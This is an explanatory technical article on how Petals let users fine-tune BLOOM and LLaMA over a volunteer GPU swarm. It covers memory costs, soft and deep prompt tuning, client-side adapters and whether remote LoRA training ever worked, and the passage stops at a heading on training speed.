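# Fine-tuning large language models through Petals: prompt tuning and adapters over a shared swarm

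## Why was fine-tuning a very large model out of reach, and what did Petals offer?

Petals is open-source software for running and adapting language models too large for any one participant's computer. Each volunteer loads some of a model's layers onto a graphics card (GPU), and the software links the volunteers' machines over the internet into one working copy that other people can use from a laptop. The developers first described it in 2022. Most of their engineering went into generating text, but Petals also let people fine-tune the shared model. Fine-tuning takes a model already trained on a huge body of general text and trains it further on one's own examples, for example to sort reviews into good and bad or to talk like a chosen character.

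The developers built Petals for BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a neural network). BigScience, a year-long research workshop coordinated by the company Hugging Face and joined by several hundred volunteers, released BLOOM in July 2022. According to *BLOOM* (2022), training the model took about three and a half months on 384 Nvidia A100 GPUs, each with 80 GB of memory, in a French public supercomputer. Anyone could download the model, but it was hard to load and even harder to train further.

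### The memory bill

BLOOM has 176,247,271,424 parameters, according to the model card reproduced in *Stronger Together* (2023). About 3.6 billion of them are in the embedding table, which turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector. Nearly all the rest are in 70 blocks, each of which is a transformer layer with an attention step, a feed-forward network and some normalisation.

At the usual two bytes per parameter, the weights take up 352 GB, the figure given in *PETALS* (Borzunov, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2022). BigScience (2022) listed them at 329 GB, which is the same quantity in binary gigabytes. The weights are too large for four A100s and would fill 44 gaming cards with 8 GB each.

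Training a model takes more memory than just holding it. In each step, the computer runs some examples through the model, measures the error (the loss), and works backwards to find how the loss would change with each parameter being trained. These rates of change are the gradients, and an optimiser uses them to adjust the parameters. Adam, the most common optimiser, also keeps two running averages for each of these parameters, one of its gradient (the momentum) and one of the gradient's square (the variance).

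Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019), in *ZeRO*, worked out what this costs in mixed-precision training, where the heavy computation uses 16-bit numbers and the optimiser keeps more exact 32-bit ones. Their count comes to 16 bytes per parameter. For BLOOM:

| Item in memory | Bytes per parameter | Total for 176 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, 16-bit | 2 | 352 GB |
| Gradients, 16-bit | 2 | 352 GB |
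| Second copy of the weights, 32-bit | 4 | 704 GB |
| Adam's momentum, 32-bit | 4 | 704 GB |
| Adam's variance, 32-bit | 4 | 704 GB |
| Sum | 16 | 2,816 GB |

This accounts for the "almost 3 TB" that Borzunov and colleagues quote for fine-tuning BLOOM. That much data would fill 36 A100s, and it excludes the activations, the vectors that pass from one block to the next and that the backward computation needs again. Rajbhandari and colleagues put the activations at around 60 GB for a 100-billion-parameter model on a batch of 32 sequences, even with a standard memory-saving technique. BigScience used a similar total when training the model, with one copy spread over 48 GPUs and 60 GB in use on each, or 2,880 GB in all. The two totals are this close partly by luck, since memory in use on a GPU includes more than the five items above.

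Sixteen bytes per parameter is a convention for one popular training recipe, and an optimiser that uses less memory would lower the figure. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still uses this count. The most important point for Petals is that fourteen of the sixteen bytes are needed only because training will change the parameters.

### Offloading and hosted models

Someone without a cluster had two main alternatives in 2022. The first was offloading, which keeps most of the data in ordinary memory or on disk and copies it to the GPU when needed. *ZeRO-Offload* (Ren, Rajbhandari and colleagues, 2021) moved the gradients, the optimiser's data and the optimiser's arithmetic to the main processor, and so could train a 13-billion-parameter model on a single GPU. But it left the 16-bit weights on the GPU. Those weights take 26 GB for 13 billion parameters and 352 GB for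 BLOOM, so this version of offloading could not fit BLOOM on a single GPU.

Rajbhandari, Ruwase and colleagues (2021) went further in *ZeRO-Infinity*, using solid-state disks as well as main memory. They reported that their system could fine-tune trillion-parameter models on one DGX-2, an Nvidia machine with 16 GPUs. A model of BLOOM's size was therefore within reach of a well-funded lab, which could fine-tune it on a single machine, but Ren and colleagues priced 16 such GPUs at over $100,000.

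Offloading on a cheaper computer is limited by the speed of the connection between memory and GPU. In *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet*, Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues (2023) calculated the transfer time for OPT-175B, a model of almost the same size from Meta. Moving its 350 GB of weights once over a link that carries 31.5 GB a second takes 11 seconds. Each training step moves them twice, for the forward and backward passes, so the transfers take 22 seconds, not counting computation. The computer also needs enough main memory to hold the weights, and many do not have it.

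This objection is weaker for training than for chatting. A chatbot produces one token at a time and waits 11 seconds for each, but a training step can push thousands of tokens through a layer while that layer is on the GPU, so those tokens share the delay. Borzunov and colleagues acknowledge that offloading can be efficient when there are many tokens to process together.

The other alternative was a hosted API, where a company runs the model and customers send it text over the internet. This solves the hardware problem, but Borzunov and colleagues point out that such services usually gave no way to inspect the model's internal states or change the path of the computation. That rules out most do-it-yourself training methods, because improving something that feeds into the model requires gradients passed back through the model, and an interface that returns only text doesn't provide them. Yandex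 Research's *Petals* (2023) also warns that a provider may withdraw a model, leaving nobody able to repeat an experiment that used it.

### Training a small part

By 2022, researchers could avoid needing most of the 3 TB by using parameter-efficient fine-tuning, in which the user trains a small number of extra parameters and keeps most or all of the original weights frozen. The computation uses the frozen weights but never updates them. Three of these methods are relevant to Petals.

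Prompt tuning trains a "soft prompt", a few artificial token vectors placed before the real input. In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) found that, for T5 models, it matched training the whole model once the models had billions of parameters.

Adapters are small trainable modules added to a frozen network. In *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP* (2019), each adapter reduces a vector to a few dimensions, expands it back to its full size, and adds the result to the original vector.

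LoRA (low-rank adaptation) keeps a weight matrix W inside a block fixed and adds the product of two thin trainable matrices, B and A, so the layer computes with W + BA.

The memory savings can be large. BLOOM's vectors have 14,336 entries, so a soft prompt 16 tokens long has 229,376 parameters. Adam needs 16 bytes for each parameter, or less than 4 MB in total.

But the frozen weights still have to be stored somewhere. On GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model, the method in *LoRA* (2021) cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of 10,000 but GPU memory by a factor of only 3. Freezing a weight removes fourteen of the sixteen bytes needed per parameter, but the two bytes that store the weight itself remain. Petals addressed this remaining problem, which meant that someone who wanted to train a 4 MB prompt for BLOOM still had to find room for 352 GB of model, or about half that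 after rounding the weights to 8 bits.

### Borrowing the rest of the model

The same eight people wrote both of the main papers on Petals, and they developed the system as part of BigScience. At the time of the first paper, Alexander Borzunov and Max Ryabinin belonged to both HSE University and the Russian technology company Yandex, where Dmitry Baranchuk and Artem Chumachenko also worked. Pavel Samygin was at Yandex's data school, and Tim Dettmers was at the University of Washington. Colin Raffel was at Hugging Face, and Younes Belkada was at both Hugging Face and ENS Paris-Saclay. The system's name follows from that of the model, BLOOM. The developers explain in Petals' *FAQ* (2023) that each volunteer serves a petal and together they make up the bloom.

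The first packaged release of Petals ran only BLOOM. According to Petals' *Releases*, release 1.1.2 added BLOOMZ, a version of BLOOM that follows instructions; 2.0.0 added Meta's LLaMA and Llama 2, for both fine-tuning and text generation; and 2.2.0 added the Falcon models. The largest Falcon, with 180 billion parameters, was at first available only through the project's chat page, because the developers were unsure whether its licence let them offer a programming interface. A later Petals README also lists Mixtral and Llama 3.1, the latter with up to 405 billion parameters. Development has since stopped or nearly stopped. By mid-2026, Ecosyste.ms, an index of software repositories, showed no new code for more than a year.

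A machine in Petals can act as a server, a client, or both. A server is a volunteer's machine that holds some consecutive blocks and runs them for others. A client is the program on the user's own computer. It holds the embeddings, which for BLOOM are about 2% of the parameters, and leaves the blocks to the servers. All the servers for one model form a swarm. The client first finds a chain of servers that together cover every block from first to last. It then sends its vectors to the first server, gets new vectors back, sends those to the next server, and continues to the end of the chain.

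Borzunov and colleagues estimate that a full chain needs 44 volunteer servers in the worst case, dividing 352 GB of weights by 8 GB per server. Storing the weights in 8 bits halves that to 22. In practice, 22 cards with 8 GB each would not have been enough. According to the FAQ, one 8-bit BLOOM block takes 3 GiB with its working caches, and each GPU needs another 2 to 3 GiB for temporary data. An 8 GB card therefore has room for at most two blocks, so BLOOM's 70 blocks need at least 35 cards. The chain is much shorter with bigger cards. In one of the developers' tests, three A100s held all of BLOOM.

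### Clients own what they train

Everything about fine-tuning in Petals depends on one rule. The client owns the trained parameters, and the servers never update theirs.

A server computes a function y = f(x, θ), where x is the batch of vectors it receives, y is the batch it outputs, and θ is the weights of its blocks. In ordinary training, the backward pass would compute both ∂L/∂x, how the loss L changes with the input, and ∂L/∂θ, how it changes with the weights, which an optimiser would use to update the blocks. A Petals server computes only ∂L/∂x and returns it. This is enough for the client to calculate the gradients for its own prompt or adapter and update that prompt or adapter locally with an ordinary optimiser.

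Keeping θ fixed on the servers saves them the fourteen extra bytes per parameter, so a card that can run a block can, more or less, also help to train through it. It also lets people train for different tasks on the same servers. If servers did apply updates, a user training BLOOM to classify reviews and another training it to write dialogue would both be changing the same weights, and each user's prompt would be adapting to a model that the other kept changing. With θ fixed, the server's answer to one client does not depend on what any other client is training. Borzunov and colleagues note that this holds even when a client sends learned values such as soft prompts to a server, because the server handles them like any other input.

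Users still compete for server time. When Borzunov and colleagues had eight clients generate text at once on twelve simulated servers, each ran about 20% slower than it would have alone.

Because the trainable part is local, users can write it as ordinary code in PyTorch, the standard library for neural networks, without knowing anything about networking. Yandex Research describes users inserting adapters between blocks this way, at points where the vectors pass over the network anyway.

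### What the project said users could train

Petals' *FAQ* (2023) explains most fully what the developers allowed users to train. Users could train soft prompts, or adapters with a small number of parameters ("usually < 5% of LLM weights"), which they stored on their own machines. They could also train the input and output embeddings, because the client already held them. They could not train the blocks, because every other client was using the same ones. This ruled out training a model from scratch, for which the developers suggested hivemind, their library for decentralised training, on which Petals runs. They had trained several models with hivemind, all much smaller than BLOOM.

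Other statements from the project sound broader, such as "any fine-tuning and sampling methods" on the Petals package page and "training entire layers" in the introduction to the 2022 paper. Under the rule above, the second phrase can only mean layers that the client keeps and runs itself. The FAQ also lists LoRA as a supported method, but this is less straightforward because LoRA's matrices belong inside the blocks, which are on other people's machines.

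A client may not have enough memory to train all the parameters it is allowed to train. Five per cent of BLOOM is 8.8 billion parameters, and at 16 bytes each the client would need about 140 GB for them. Training even the embeddings with Adam in mixed precision would take some 58 GB, whereas the developers asked for 12 GB of RAM for a client that only generates text. Only methods that train very few parameters, especially soft prompts, really suited a laptop.

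The FAQ's justification for the limit is that a model must learn far less for one task than it already knows, so a few extra parameters usually suffice. This is plausible and consistent with Lester and colleagues' results with T5, but it is only a reason to expect good results from BLOOM, not a measurement of them.

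## How did prompt tuning work through other people's computers?

Borzunov and colleagues explain training in Petals with the example of a soft prompt for text classification, where the program must sort each sentence into one of two classes, such as positive and negative. The user trains the prompt and a classification head, a small matrix that turns BLOOM's final vector into one score per class. With 16 prompt tokens and a batch of eight 128-token sentences, one training step goes like this:

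1. The client looks up each token in its own embedding table, which gives 128 vectors of 14,336 numbers for each sentence.
2. It puts the 16 prompt vectors in front, making 144 vectors per sentence.
3. It sends these activations through the chain of servers and gets back the output of block 70.
4. It applies the head to the final vector of each sentence's last token and computes the cross-entropy loss, which is large when the correct class got a low probability.
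5. It calculates how the loss changes with block 70's output and sends this gradient to the last server. That server returns the gradient for its own input, which the client sends to the server before it, and so on back to block 1.
6. The first 16 positions of the gradient from block 1 belong to the prompt. An ordinary PyTorch optimiser on the client uses them to update the prompt, and uses the locally computed gradient for the head to update the head.

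The client then starts on the next batch.

### Why frozen blocks need a backward pass

Since nobody is changing the blocks' weights, one might expect the servers' work to end with the forward pass. But the prompt affects the loss only through the blocks. Write P for the prompt, E(x) for the embedded text, and hᵢ for the output of block i, which has weights θᵢ:

h₀ = [P; E(x)], hᵢ = fᵢ(hᵢ₋₁, θᵢ), L = loss(head(h₇₀), label)

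By the chain rule, the gradient at the input is a product with one factor for each block:

∂L/∂h₀ = ∂L/∂h₇₀ · ∂h₇₀/∂h₆₉ · … · ∂h₁/∂h₀

The prompt's gradient is the part of ∂L/∂h₀ at the first 16 positions. The client can compute ∂L/∂h₇₀ on its own, because it runs the head and computes the loss locally. Each of the other factors depends on a block's weights, which only the servers have. The client could avoid the backward pass by changing each prompt number slightly and measuring the effect on the loss, but a 16-token prompt has 229,376 numbers, so each training step would take that many extra forward passes.

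Freezing the weights still saves some work, since a server can skip computing their gradients. For a simple layer y = Wx, it computes the gradient for the input, Wᵀ(∂L/∂y), but not the gradient for the weights, (∂L/∂y)xᵀ.

### How remote blocks behave like local ones

PyTorch's autograd engine records each operation in the forward pass, then works back through the record, applying each operation's gradient rule. Programmers can add an operation by writing both its computation and its gradient rule. The Petals client code defines the whole chain of servers as one such operation. Its forward function sends activations through the swarm, and its backward function sends gradients through in the opposite direction.

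Ryabinin (2023), in *Petals communication protocol*, says that RemoteSequential is the part of the model that calls this operation. It replaces the stack of blocks in an ordinary model. Users can therefore write the standard training loop, including `loss.backward()`, and autograd handles 70 remote blocks as one more operation between the prompt and the head. One of the Petals developers' tests runs vectors through remote blocks, calls the backward pass, and checks that a gradient comes back.

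During the forward pass, the client saves the activations it sends to each server and notes which blocks that server ran. A backward request contains those activations, the incoming gradient and any prompts for individual blocks, so the server doesn't have to keep anything for the client between the two passes.

Servers use a form of gradient checkpointing, a common technique that saves memory by recomputing activations instead of storing them, which adds computation. According to the server code in Peretokin and Borzunov (2023), a server that gets a backward request first runs its blocks forward again to recover the input to each one, skipping the last block because it doesn't need that block's output. It then goes through the blocks from last to first, giving each one only its input and the gradient of its output, so the block has to run forward once more to rebuild its internal values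 before it can compute a gradient. A backward request therefore takes nearly three times as much arithmetic as a forward request.

The client also splits large batches into pieces of at most 1,024 tokens and sends the pieces out in parallel. In the developers' later sentiment example, each sentence takes up 72 positions (8 for the prompt and 64 for text), so a batch of 32 sentences is split into pieces of 14, 14 and 4. Each piece can take its own route through the swarm. The client then joins the results, so the optimiser still makes one update per batch.

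### When a server disappears

Volunteers can switch off their machines at any time. If one does so during training, the client can repeat the failed request on any other server with the same blocks. The whole text goes through a server in one request, and the client still has the activations it sent. Training never changes the blocks' weights, so the replacement doesn't need to fetch an updated version.

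Borzunov and colleagues describe recovery as discarding the incomplete pass and repeating the request, but the client code repeats less of the work. If a server fails during the forward pass, the client keeps the results from earlier servers and plans a new route from the point it had reached. If a server fails during the backward pass, the client reruns the forward pass for only that server's blocks, possibly dividing them among several replacements, and then continues the backward pass.

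Generation is harder because the model produces one token at a time, and each new token attends to all the earlier ones. To avoid recomputing everything at each step, servers store attention keys and values, which are vectors computed from the earlier tokens. If a server goes offline, its stored vectors are lost. The client must then send the replacement all the past inputs for the blocks that server ran, so that the replacement can rebuild the vectors before generation continues.

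Borzunov and colleagues liken recovery in training to a generation method that stores no keys or values. They tested that method on a 7.1-billion-parameter BLOOM model with simulated failures. For 128 tokens, it ran at 3.44 steps a second both without failures and when 1% of transfers between servers failed. Generation that stored keys and values but restarted from scratch after each failure slowed from 17.1 steps a second without failures to 0.18 at the 1% failure rate. The developers also shut down random servers during fine-tuning to check that the gradients were still correct, but they describe this check as qualitative and give no figures.

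Repeating a request helps only if another server has the missing blocks. Clients retried forever until Petals release 1.1.3 added an option to limit the number of attempts. A retry starts only after an error. This client code checks that a server's output has the right shape, but not that the numbers are right.

The client has no comparable protection. The prompt and the optimiser's data exist only on the user's machine, and the developers' sentiment notebook doesn't save them to disk. If the session crashed, the user would have to start again.

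### A prompt for every block

Ordinary prompt tuning adds trained vectors only at the model's input. Deep prompt tuning trains a separate set for each block, so the user can directly influence every stage of the computation. Dmitry Baranchuk and a co-author added it to the Petals code on 12 August 2022, which let clients include prompts in their forward and backward requests.

With n prompt tokens, vectors of d numbers and B blocks, ordinary prompt tuning trains n × d parameters and deep prompt tuning trains n × d × B. For BLOOM-176B with 16 prompt tokens:

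| | Prompt tuning | Deep prompt tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 16 × 14,336 | 16 × 14,336 × 70 |
| Trained parameters | 229,376 | 16,056,320 |
| Share of BLOOM's size | 0.00013% | 0.009% |
| Memory at 16 bytes per parameter | 3.7 MB | 257 MB |

A two-class head adds 28,672 parameters in either case. The client code takes one set of prompts per block, although according to a comment in the code, one fewer would be enough, presumably because the ordinary soft prompt already covers the first block.

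The client puts 16 prompt tokens in front of the text once, at the start. Before running each block, the server adds that block's 16 trained vectors to the vectors the previous block produced at those positions. This inserts no new tokens, so the sequence doesn't get longer from one block to the next.

For BLOOM and LLaMA, adding a vector can achieve as much as replacing one. In these models, each position takes in information only from itself and earlier positions. Because the prompt comes first, the text never affects it, so the vectors at the prompt positions are the same for every sentence. The optimiser can therefore turn them into any other vectors by learning what to add. Standard prefix tuning is a little more flexible because it trains the attention keys and values separately, which takes twice as many parameters.

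Addition also makes the gradient easy to compute. If the server adds Pᵢ to the input of block i, the gradient for Pᵢ equals the gradient at the first 16 positions of that input. As Peretokin and Borzunov show, the server copies this slice for each of its blocks and returns it with the gradient for the activations. It never stores the prompts, which arrive again with the next request.

A comment in the sentiment notebook says that deep prompts "will take more time but yield better results". Borzunov and colleagues measured slower forward passes with deep prompts, but the support for better results is a link to another group's paper, not a comparison run through Petals.

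Deep prompts also complicated generation after training. From release 2.0.0, servers could pass activations directly to each other during generation, but the server code turns this off when a request includes deep prompts, so the activations go through the client instead. According to the Petals release notes, version 2.1.0 broke generation with prefix-tuned models, and version 2.2.0 fixed it.

### The developers' examples

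The most detailed example is a notebook, a document of runnable code, that trains a prompt on SST-2, a dataset of sentences from film reviews labeled positive or negative. The notebook runs in Google Colab, which lends out computers through a web browser, so the user can train a prompt for a very large model from a borrowed machine with one modest GPU.

The model used in the notebooks changed several times. Their introductions described a 6-billion-parameter test model while the code ran BLOOM-176B, and Borzunov corrected them in *Fix fine-tuning notebooks intros* after users became confused. A later version, Petals' *Distributed Bloom for Text Classification using Prompt Tuning*, used the 7.1-billion-parameter BLOOM by default and suggested moving to the full model once the code worked. The developers switched to LLaMA-65B on 12 July 2023, according to the Petals (2023) repository, and the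 new version is Petals' *Distributed LLaMA for Text Classification using Prompt Tuning*.

| Setting | BLOOM version | LLaMA version |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters in the model | 7.1 billion | 65 billion |
| Prompt tokens | 16 | 8 |
| Longest text, in tokens | 64 | 64 |
| Sentences per batch | 16 | 32 |
| Starting learning rate | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Passes through the data (epochs) | 3 | 3 |
| Learning rate reaches zero after | 1 epoch | 3 epochs |
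| Mixed precision with loss scaling | No | Yes |

Both versions train an ordinary soft prompt by default, with deep prompts as an option. LLaMA-65B's vectors have 8,192 entries, so its prompt and head together have only 81,920 trainable parameters. The code measures accuracy on separate validation sentences after each epoch and sends the result to an online logging service. But the developers published both notebooks with empty output cells, so neither shows the accuracy.

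A second notebook trains a chatbot to reply with a particular personality, using PersonaChat, a collection of conversations between people playing assigned characters. After Borzunov's correction, the notebook described this as prompt tuning for BLOOM, and its code ran the 176-billion-parameter version. An early README, shown in Petals' *Add sst-2 example*, presented it as the project's example of deep prompt tuning. Because a chatbot predicts words, the client uses BLOOM's output embeddings instead of a classifier's two-class head. The developers reported no score for how well the chatbot kept to its character.

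In release 2.0.0, the developers also added deep prompt tuning to the "Getting started" notebook. They describe the task as a dummy one in the release notes. A newcomer can use it to check that training runs, but it has no benchmark accuracy.

### Repairing the SST-2 notebook

In *Fix convergence issues and switch to LLaMA in the SST-2 example*, Ryabinin changed the learning-rate schedule, number formats and batch size, and removed a second example that trained an adapter.

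The mistake in the schedule is easy to make. The learning rate sets how far the optimiser moves the parameters at each step. The notebook lowered it in a straight line from 0.01 to zero, so that at step t of a schedule T steps long the rate was:

0.01 × max(0, 1 − t/T)

The old code set T to the number of batches in one epoch but trained for three epochs. SST-2 has 67,349 training sentences, which make 4,209 full batches of 16, so the learning rate reached zero after 4,209 steps and the remaining 8,418 steps changed nothing. Volunteers' GPUs still ran every forward and backward pass for those last two epochs. Validation accuracy would have stopped changing after the first epoch.

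Ryabinin multiplied T by the number of epochs. With batches of 32, an epoch has 2,104 steps, so the new schedule lasts 6,312 steps. The run has half as many steps as before, but all of them update the prompt. With the larger batch, each gradient is averaged over twice as many sentences and is less noisy.

The change in number formats deals with very small gradients. The repaired notebook trains in mixed precision, using float16 as the 16-bit format. Float16 can't represent positive numbers much below 0.00000006, so smaller gradients become zero. Loss scaling avoids this by multiplying the loss by a large number before the backward pass and dividing the gradients by that number before the optimiser uses them.

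This scaling works across the swarm without any change to the servers. The chain rule only multiplies and adds, so if the client makes the gradient at block 70 a thousand times larger, the gradient that returns from block 1 is a thousand times larger too. Scaling can also protect gradients on the servers, which convert each incoming gradient to the number format of their own blocks. If that format is float16, an unscaled gradient could round to zero there even if the client had calculated it accurately.

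In the 2.0.0 release notes, the developers credit "improved hyperparameters for a stable training", but don't say which change made the difference. The schedule may not have been the main cause of the instability. Lowering the learning rate to zero after one epoch is reasonable for a one-epoch run, and any harm would probably be that the prompt stopped improving too soon. The number formats, the batch size or the change of model could have mattered more. Ryabinin changed them all in the same commit, and the developers published no training curves from before or after it.

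## Which adapters could a user train, and did they include LoRA?

Ryabinin repaired the SST-2 notebook and deleted its second half in the same commit. The deleted half, under the heading "Beyond soft-prompt tuning", trained a small adapter in the middle of BLOOM, with remote blocks on either side.

### Cutting the chain

In the client code, users can slice the chain of remote blocks like a Python list. A slice, such as the first six blocks, is a PyTorch module that takes and returns activations. The user can run those activations through a module on their own computer, then pass the result to another slice. An ordinary training loop works across the remote and local parts.

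The local module can do any computation, as long as its output vectors match the next block's input width. Borzunov and colleagues suggest that such modules could allow retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model uses documents that it looks up. But the client can insert modules only between blocks, not between the attention step and the feed-forward network of the same block, because a server runs both within a single request.

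During training, cutting the chain between two servers adds no traffic, because activations already return to the client after every server, but a cut in the middle of a server's blocks turns one request into two.

### The adapter classifier

The deleted example classified film reviews with the 7.1-billion-parameter BLOOM, whose vectors have 4,096 entries. With the default settings, a sentence went through these steps:

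1. The client looked up the sentence's tokens in its embedding table.
2. Servers ran blocks 1 to 6.
3. The client's adapter reduced each token's vector from 4,096 numbers to 32, then expanded it back to 4,096.
4. Servers ran blocks 7 to 10.
5. The client averaged the vectors of all the tokens into one.
6. A local classification head normalised the average and turned it into two scores, one per class.

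The model's other 20 blocks never ran. The trainable parameters, all on the client, were:

| Part | Calculation | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter, narrowing layer | 4,096 × 32 + 32 | 131,104 |
| Adapter, widening layer | 32 × 4,096 + 4,096 | 135,168 |
| Head, normalisation | 2 × 4,096 | 8,192 |
| Head, scores | 4,096 × 2 + 2 | 8,194 |
| Total | | 282,658 |

The adapter alone has 266,272 parameters, about 0.004% of the model's size and four times as many as a 16-token soft prompt for the same model.

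Training it takes less remote work than training a prompt, because gradients don't have to travel all the way back to block 1. Write h₆ for the output of block 6, φ for the adapter's parameters, and a for the adapter's output:

a = adapter(h₆, φ), h₁₀ = blocks 7–10(a), L = loss(head(mean(h₁₀)), label)

∂L/∂φ = ∂L/∂h₁₀ · ∂h₁₀/∂a · ∂a/∂φ

The client can compute the first and last factors itself. Only the middle one needs the servers, and it involves just blocks 7 to 10. Blocks 1 to 6 affect the value of h₆, but the client already has that from the forward pass. Autograd stops at h₆ automatically. According to a PyTorch forum answer, *Backpropagation with requires_grad=False*, autograd works back through frozen modules only as far as the first parameter that needs a gradient. The notebook also turned off gradient recording for the embeddings, so nothing before the adapter needed a gradient.

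If we count one block's forward pass as one unit of compute and its backward pass as nearly three, a training step here takes about 10 + 4 × 3 = 22 units. Training a soft prompt through the same ten blocks would take about 10 + 10 × 3 = 40. Moving the adapter later would save more compute, but would leave fewer blocks to process its changes.

The first six blocks also give practically the same output for a sentence in every epoch, since nothing before the adapter changes. The notebook reran them each epoch, but a client could store their outputs during the first epoch and skip those blocks afterward. Storing the outputs for all of SST-2 would take about 35 GB at 64 tokens per sentence.

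### How it differs from standard adapters

The adapters in *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP* sit inside every block of a model, where a Petals client can't reach. A client could put its own adapter after every block instead, but then the activations would return to it 70 times in each forward pass through BLOOM-176B, compared with three times if three large servers each ran their blocks without interruption.

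The Petals example also had no skip connection, the step in a standard adapter that adds the result to the original vector. A skip connection lets an adapter start out changing almost nothing and move gradually away from the original model during training. In the Petals example, all the information that blocks 7 to 10 receive about a token has to pass through 32 numbers. At the start of training, those numbers come from random weights, so block 7 receives vectors unlike any it received when BigScience trained BLOOM. The adapter has to learn to pass on useful information before it can improve on the original model.

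The code had other problems. The average in step 5 included the padding that brought short sentences up to 64 tokens. The learning rate reached zero after one epoch, as in the prompt-tuning half of the notebook. The accuracy check also appears to have been broken, because it passed token numbers and labels to a classifier that accepted only embeddings. The program should therefore have stopped with an error at the end of the first epoch.

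Ryabinin removed the example on 12 July 2023, in a commit whose title mentions only convergence and the switch to LLaMA. Users could still slice the chain, and the developers had fixed bugs in that feature for Petals release 1.1.5. The code sample in Petals' July 2023 README, *Run 100B+ language models at home, BitTorrent-style*, still describes fine-tuning as updating "only prompts or adapters hosted locally".

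### Could a client train LoRA?

Borzunov and colleagues write that the training interface "can also support" LoRA, and the Petals FAQ of July 2023 lists LoRA among the adapters people could use for fine-tuning. The mathematics of LoRA makes it doubtful that this would work for blocks hosted on other people's machines.

For an input x, a layer inside a block with frozen weights W and LoRA's trainable matrices B and A computes:

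y = Wx + BAx

If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to y, the gradients for the trainable matrices, added up over all tokens, are:

∂L/∂B = g(Ax)ᵀ, ∂L/∂A = Bᵀgxᵀ

Both formulas require x and g at a point inside the block. According to *LoRA*, people typically apply the method only to the attention part of each block, for example to the matrices that produce the queries and values. The client has a server's inputs and outputs, but it would need the block's weights to compute the gradient at a query matrix inside the block. The forward pass has a similar problem, because the server needs the latest A and B to compute y, and they change after every training step.

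LoRA training would require the client to send the matrices A and B with each request and the server to return their gradients. Petals already handles deep prompts this way, and clients would still own what they train.

LoRA would use more bandwidth, though. BLOOM-176B produces its queries, keys and values with a single matrix that turns 14,336 numbers into 43,008. Adding rank-8 LoRA matrices to it in all 70 blocks would take 8 × (14,336 + 43,008) × 70 = 32,112,640 parameters. With 16-bit numbers, a user would send 64 MB of parameters and receive 64 MB of gradients at each step, twice as much as for 16 deep prompt tokens.

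The Petals code gives clients no way to train adapters inside a server's blocks. The client's backward function returns gradients only for the activations and the prompts. When the server sets up a block, it checks that none of the block's parameters will accumulate gradients. After the developers added LoRA support, a client could ask a server to use a particular adapter, but the request contained only the adapter's name.

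The developers did work on a more general interface in the pull request *Forward arbitrary kwargs to remote blocks*, which would have let a client send any extra inputs to the blocks. Its examples include LoRA weights. Several problems remained unsolved. For example, the new code couldn't yet divide the extra inputs among the pieces of a large batch. One proposed rule would have split any input with a dimension equal to the length of the text, but according to a comment, a LoRA matrix's rank could happen to equal that length, so the matrix would be split by mistake. The change doesn't appear in the release notes for 2.1.0 or 2.2.0, or in a copy of the client code from June 2024.

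LoRA training inside volunteers' blocks therefore probably never worked in the standard software. This conclusion comes from reading the code, not from testing it. Someone running a private swarm could have changed the server code to add LoRA training.

The FAQ could still be right in two ways. A user could apply LoRA to the input and output embeddings, which the client holds. A user with a GPU could also load a few blocks locally, apply LoRA to them, and use the swarm for the rest. If these were the last blocks in the chain, training them wouldn't require a remote backward pass. But a gaming card could hold only one or two of BLOOM's blocks, so LoRA would affect only a small part of the model.

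### Loading finished LoRA adapters

Release 2.0.0 added a different kind of LoRA support. The commit message in the Petals repository describes it as "an option to deploy PEFT adapters to a server". PEFT is Hugging Face's library for parameter-efficient fine-tuning. The commit dates from 12 July 2023, less than half an hour before the one that removed the adapter classifier.

A server's owner could list one or more trained adapters when starting the server, which then loaded them alongside its blocks. A client chose an adapter by name when loading the model. For each request, the server switched on the adapter the client had named, if any, so clients could share a server whether or not they used an adapter. The server had to keep BA separate from W because other clients still needed the original W. With only one user, it could have merged the two into one matrix to save time.

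If a server didn't have the requested adapter, it returned an error. A client therefore needed servers with that adapter for every block the adapter changed, which for most LoRA adapters means every block in the model. Servers published which adapters they had loaded, and the software included the adapters' memory when calculating how many blocks would fit on a GPU.

The developers' example was Guanaco, a LoRA adapter that turns LLaMA into an instruction-following chatbot. The Petals README included a command for hosting part of LLaMA-65B, with Guanaco as an option, and people could try the combination in the project's chat app. Dettmers, one of the Petals developers, had trained Guanaco with other colleagues outside Petals, using QLoRA, which trains LoRA adapters on top of a model stored in 4 bits.

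The server code switches on the named adapter for backward requests as well as forward ones, so a client could in principle train a soft prompt for LLaMA with Guanaco active. Guanaco itself would stay fixed.

### Sharing trained modules

Borzunov and colleagues planned for users to share their trained modules through the Hugging Face Hub, a website where people publish models. A user would upload a module's weights and code to a Git repository, with tags for the module's task and the model it was made for. Others could then filter modules by tag, download one, and use it or train it further.

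Soft prompts are especially easy to share. A 16-token prompt for BLOOM-176B takes up less than half a megabyte in 16-bit precision, and the recipient can use it with any server that runs the right blocks. A LoRA adapter is harder to share because the recipient also has to persuade volunteers to load it. Volunteers don't have to load adapters that sit between blocks, but the recipient needs the code that specifies where to split the chain of blocks.

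Raffel argued in 2021 that people should build models the way they build open-source software, with many contributors improving a common product. The Petals developers saw sharing trained modules as a step towards this. The Petals paper proposes tracking versions of these modules, testing them on benchmarks that change over time, and eventually updating the main model too. Servers would host each new version of the model as a new set of blocks, and clients would choose which version to use.

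The blocks stay the same however many people train prompts for them, so only the collection of separate add-ons grows. Borzunov and colleagues write that as more users train the base model, "it will effectively become more capable over time", which is therefore true only in a loose sense. A prompt for sorting reviews doesn't help someone else's chatbot, and two prompts trained separately may not work well together. Updating the blocks would improve the model for everyone, but could make existing prompts and adapters work worse, because users had trained them for the old weights. The developers' proposed tags would show which version an adapter fits, but its owner might still have to retrain it.

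The LLaMA version of the SST-2 notebook ends by suggesting that users upload their trained model to the Hub. Guanaco's creators published an adapter that volunteers could load and strangers could use through the swarm, which shows that the distribution half of the plan could work. However, Guanaco is not an example of the full cycle the paper describes, in which someone trains a module through Petals and another user builds on it.

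## How fast was training over the swarm, and what limited it?

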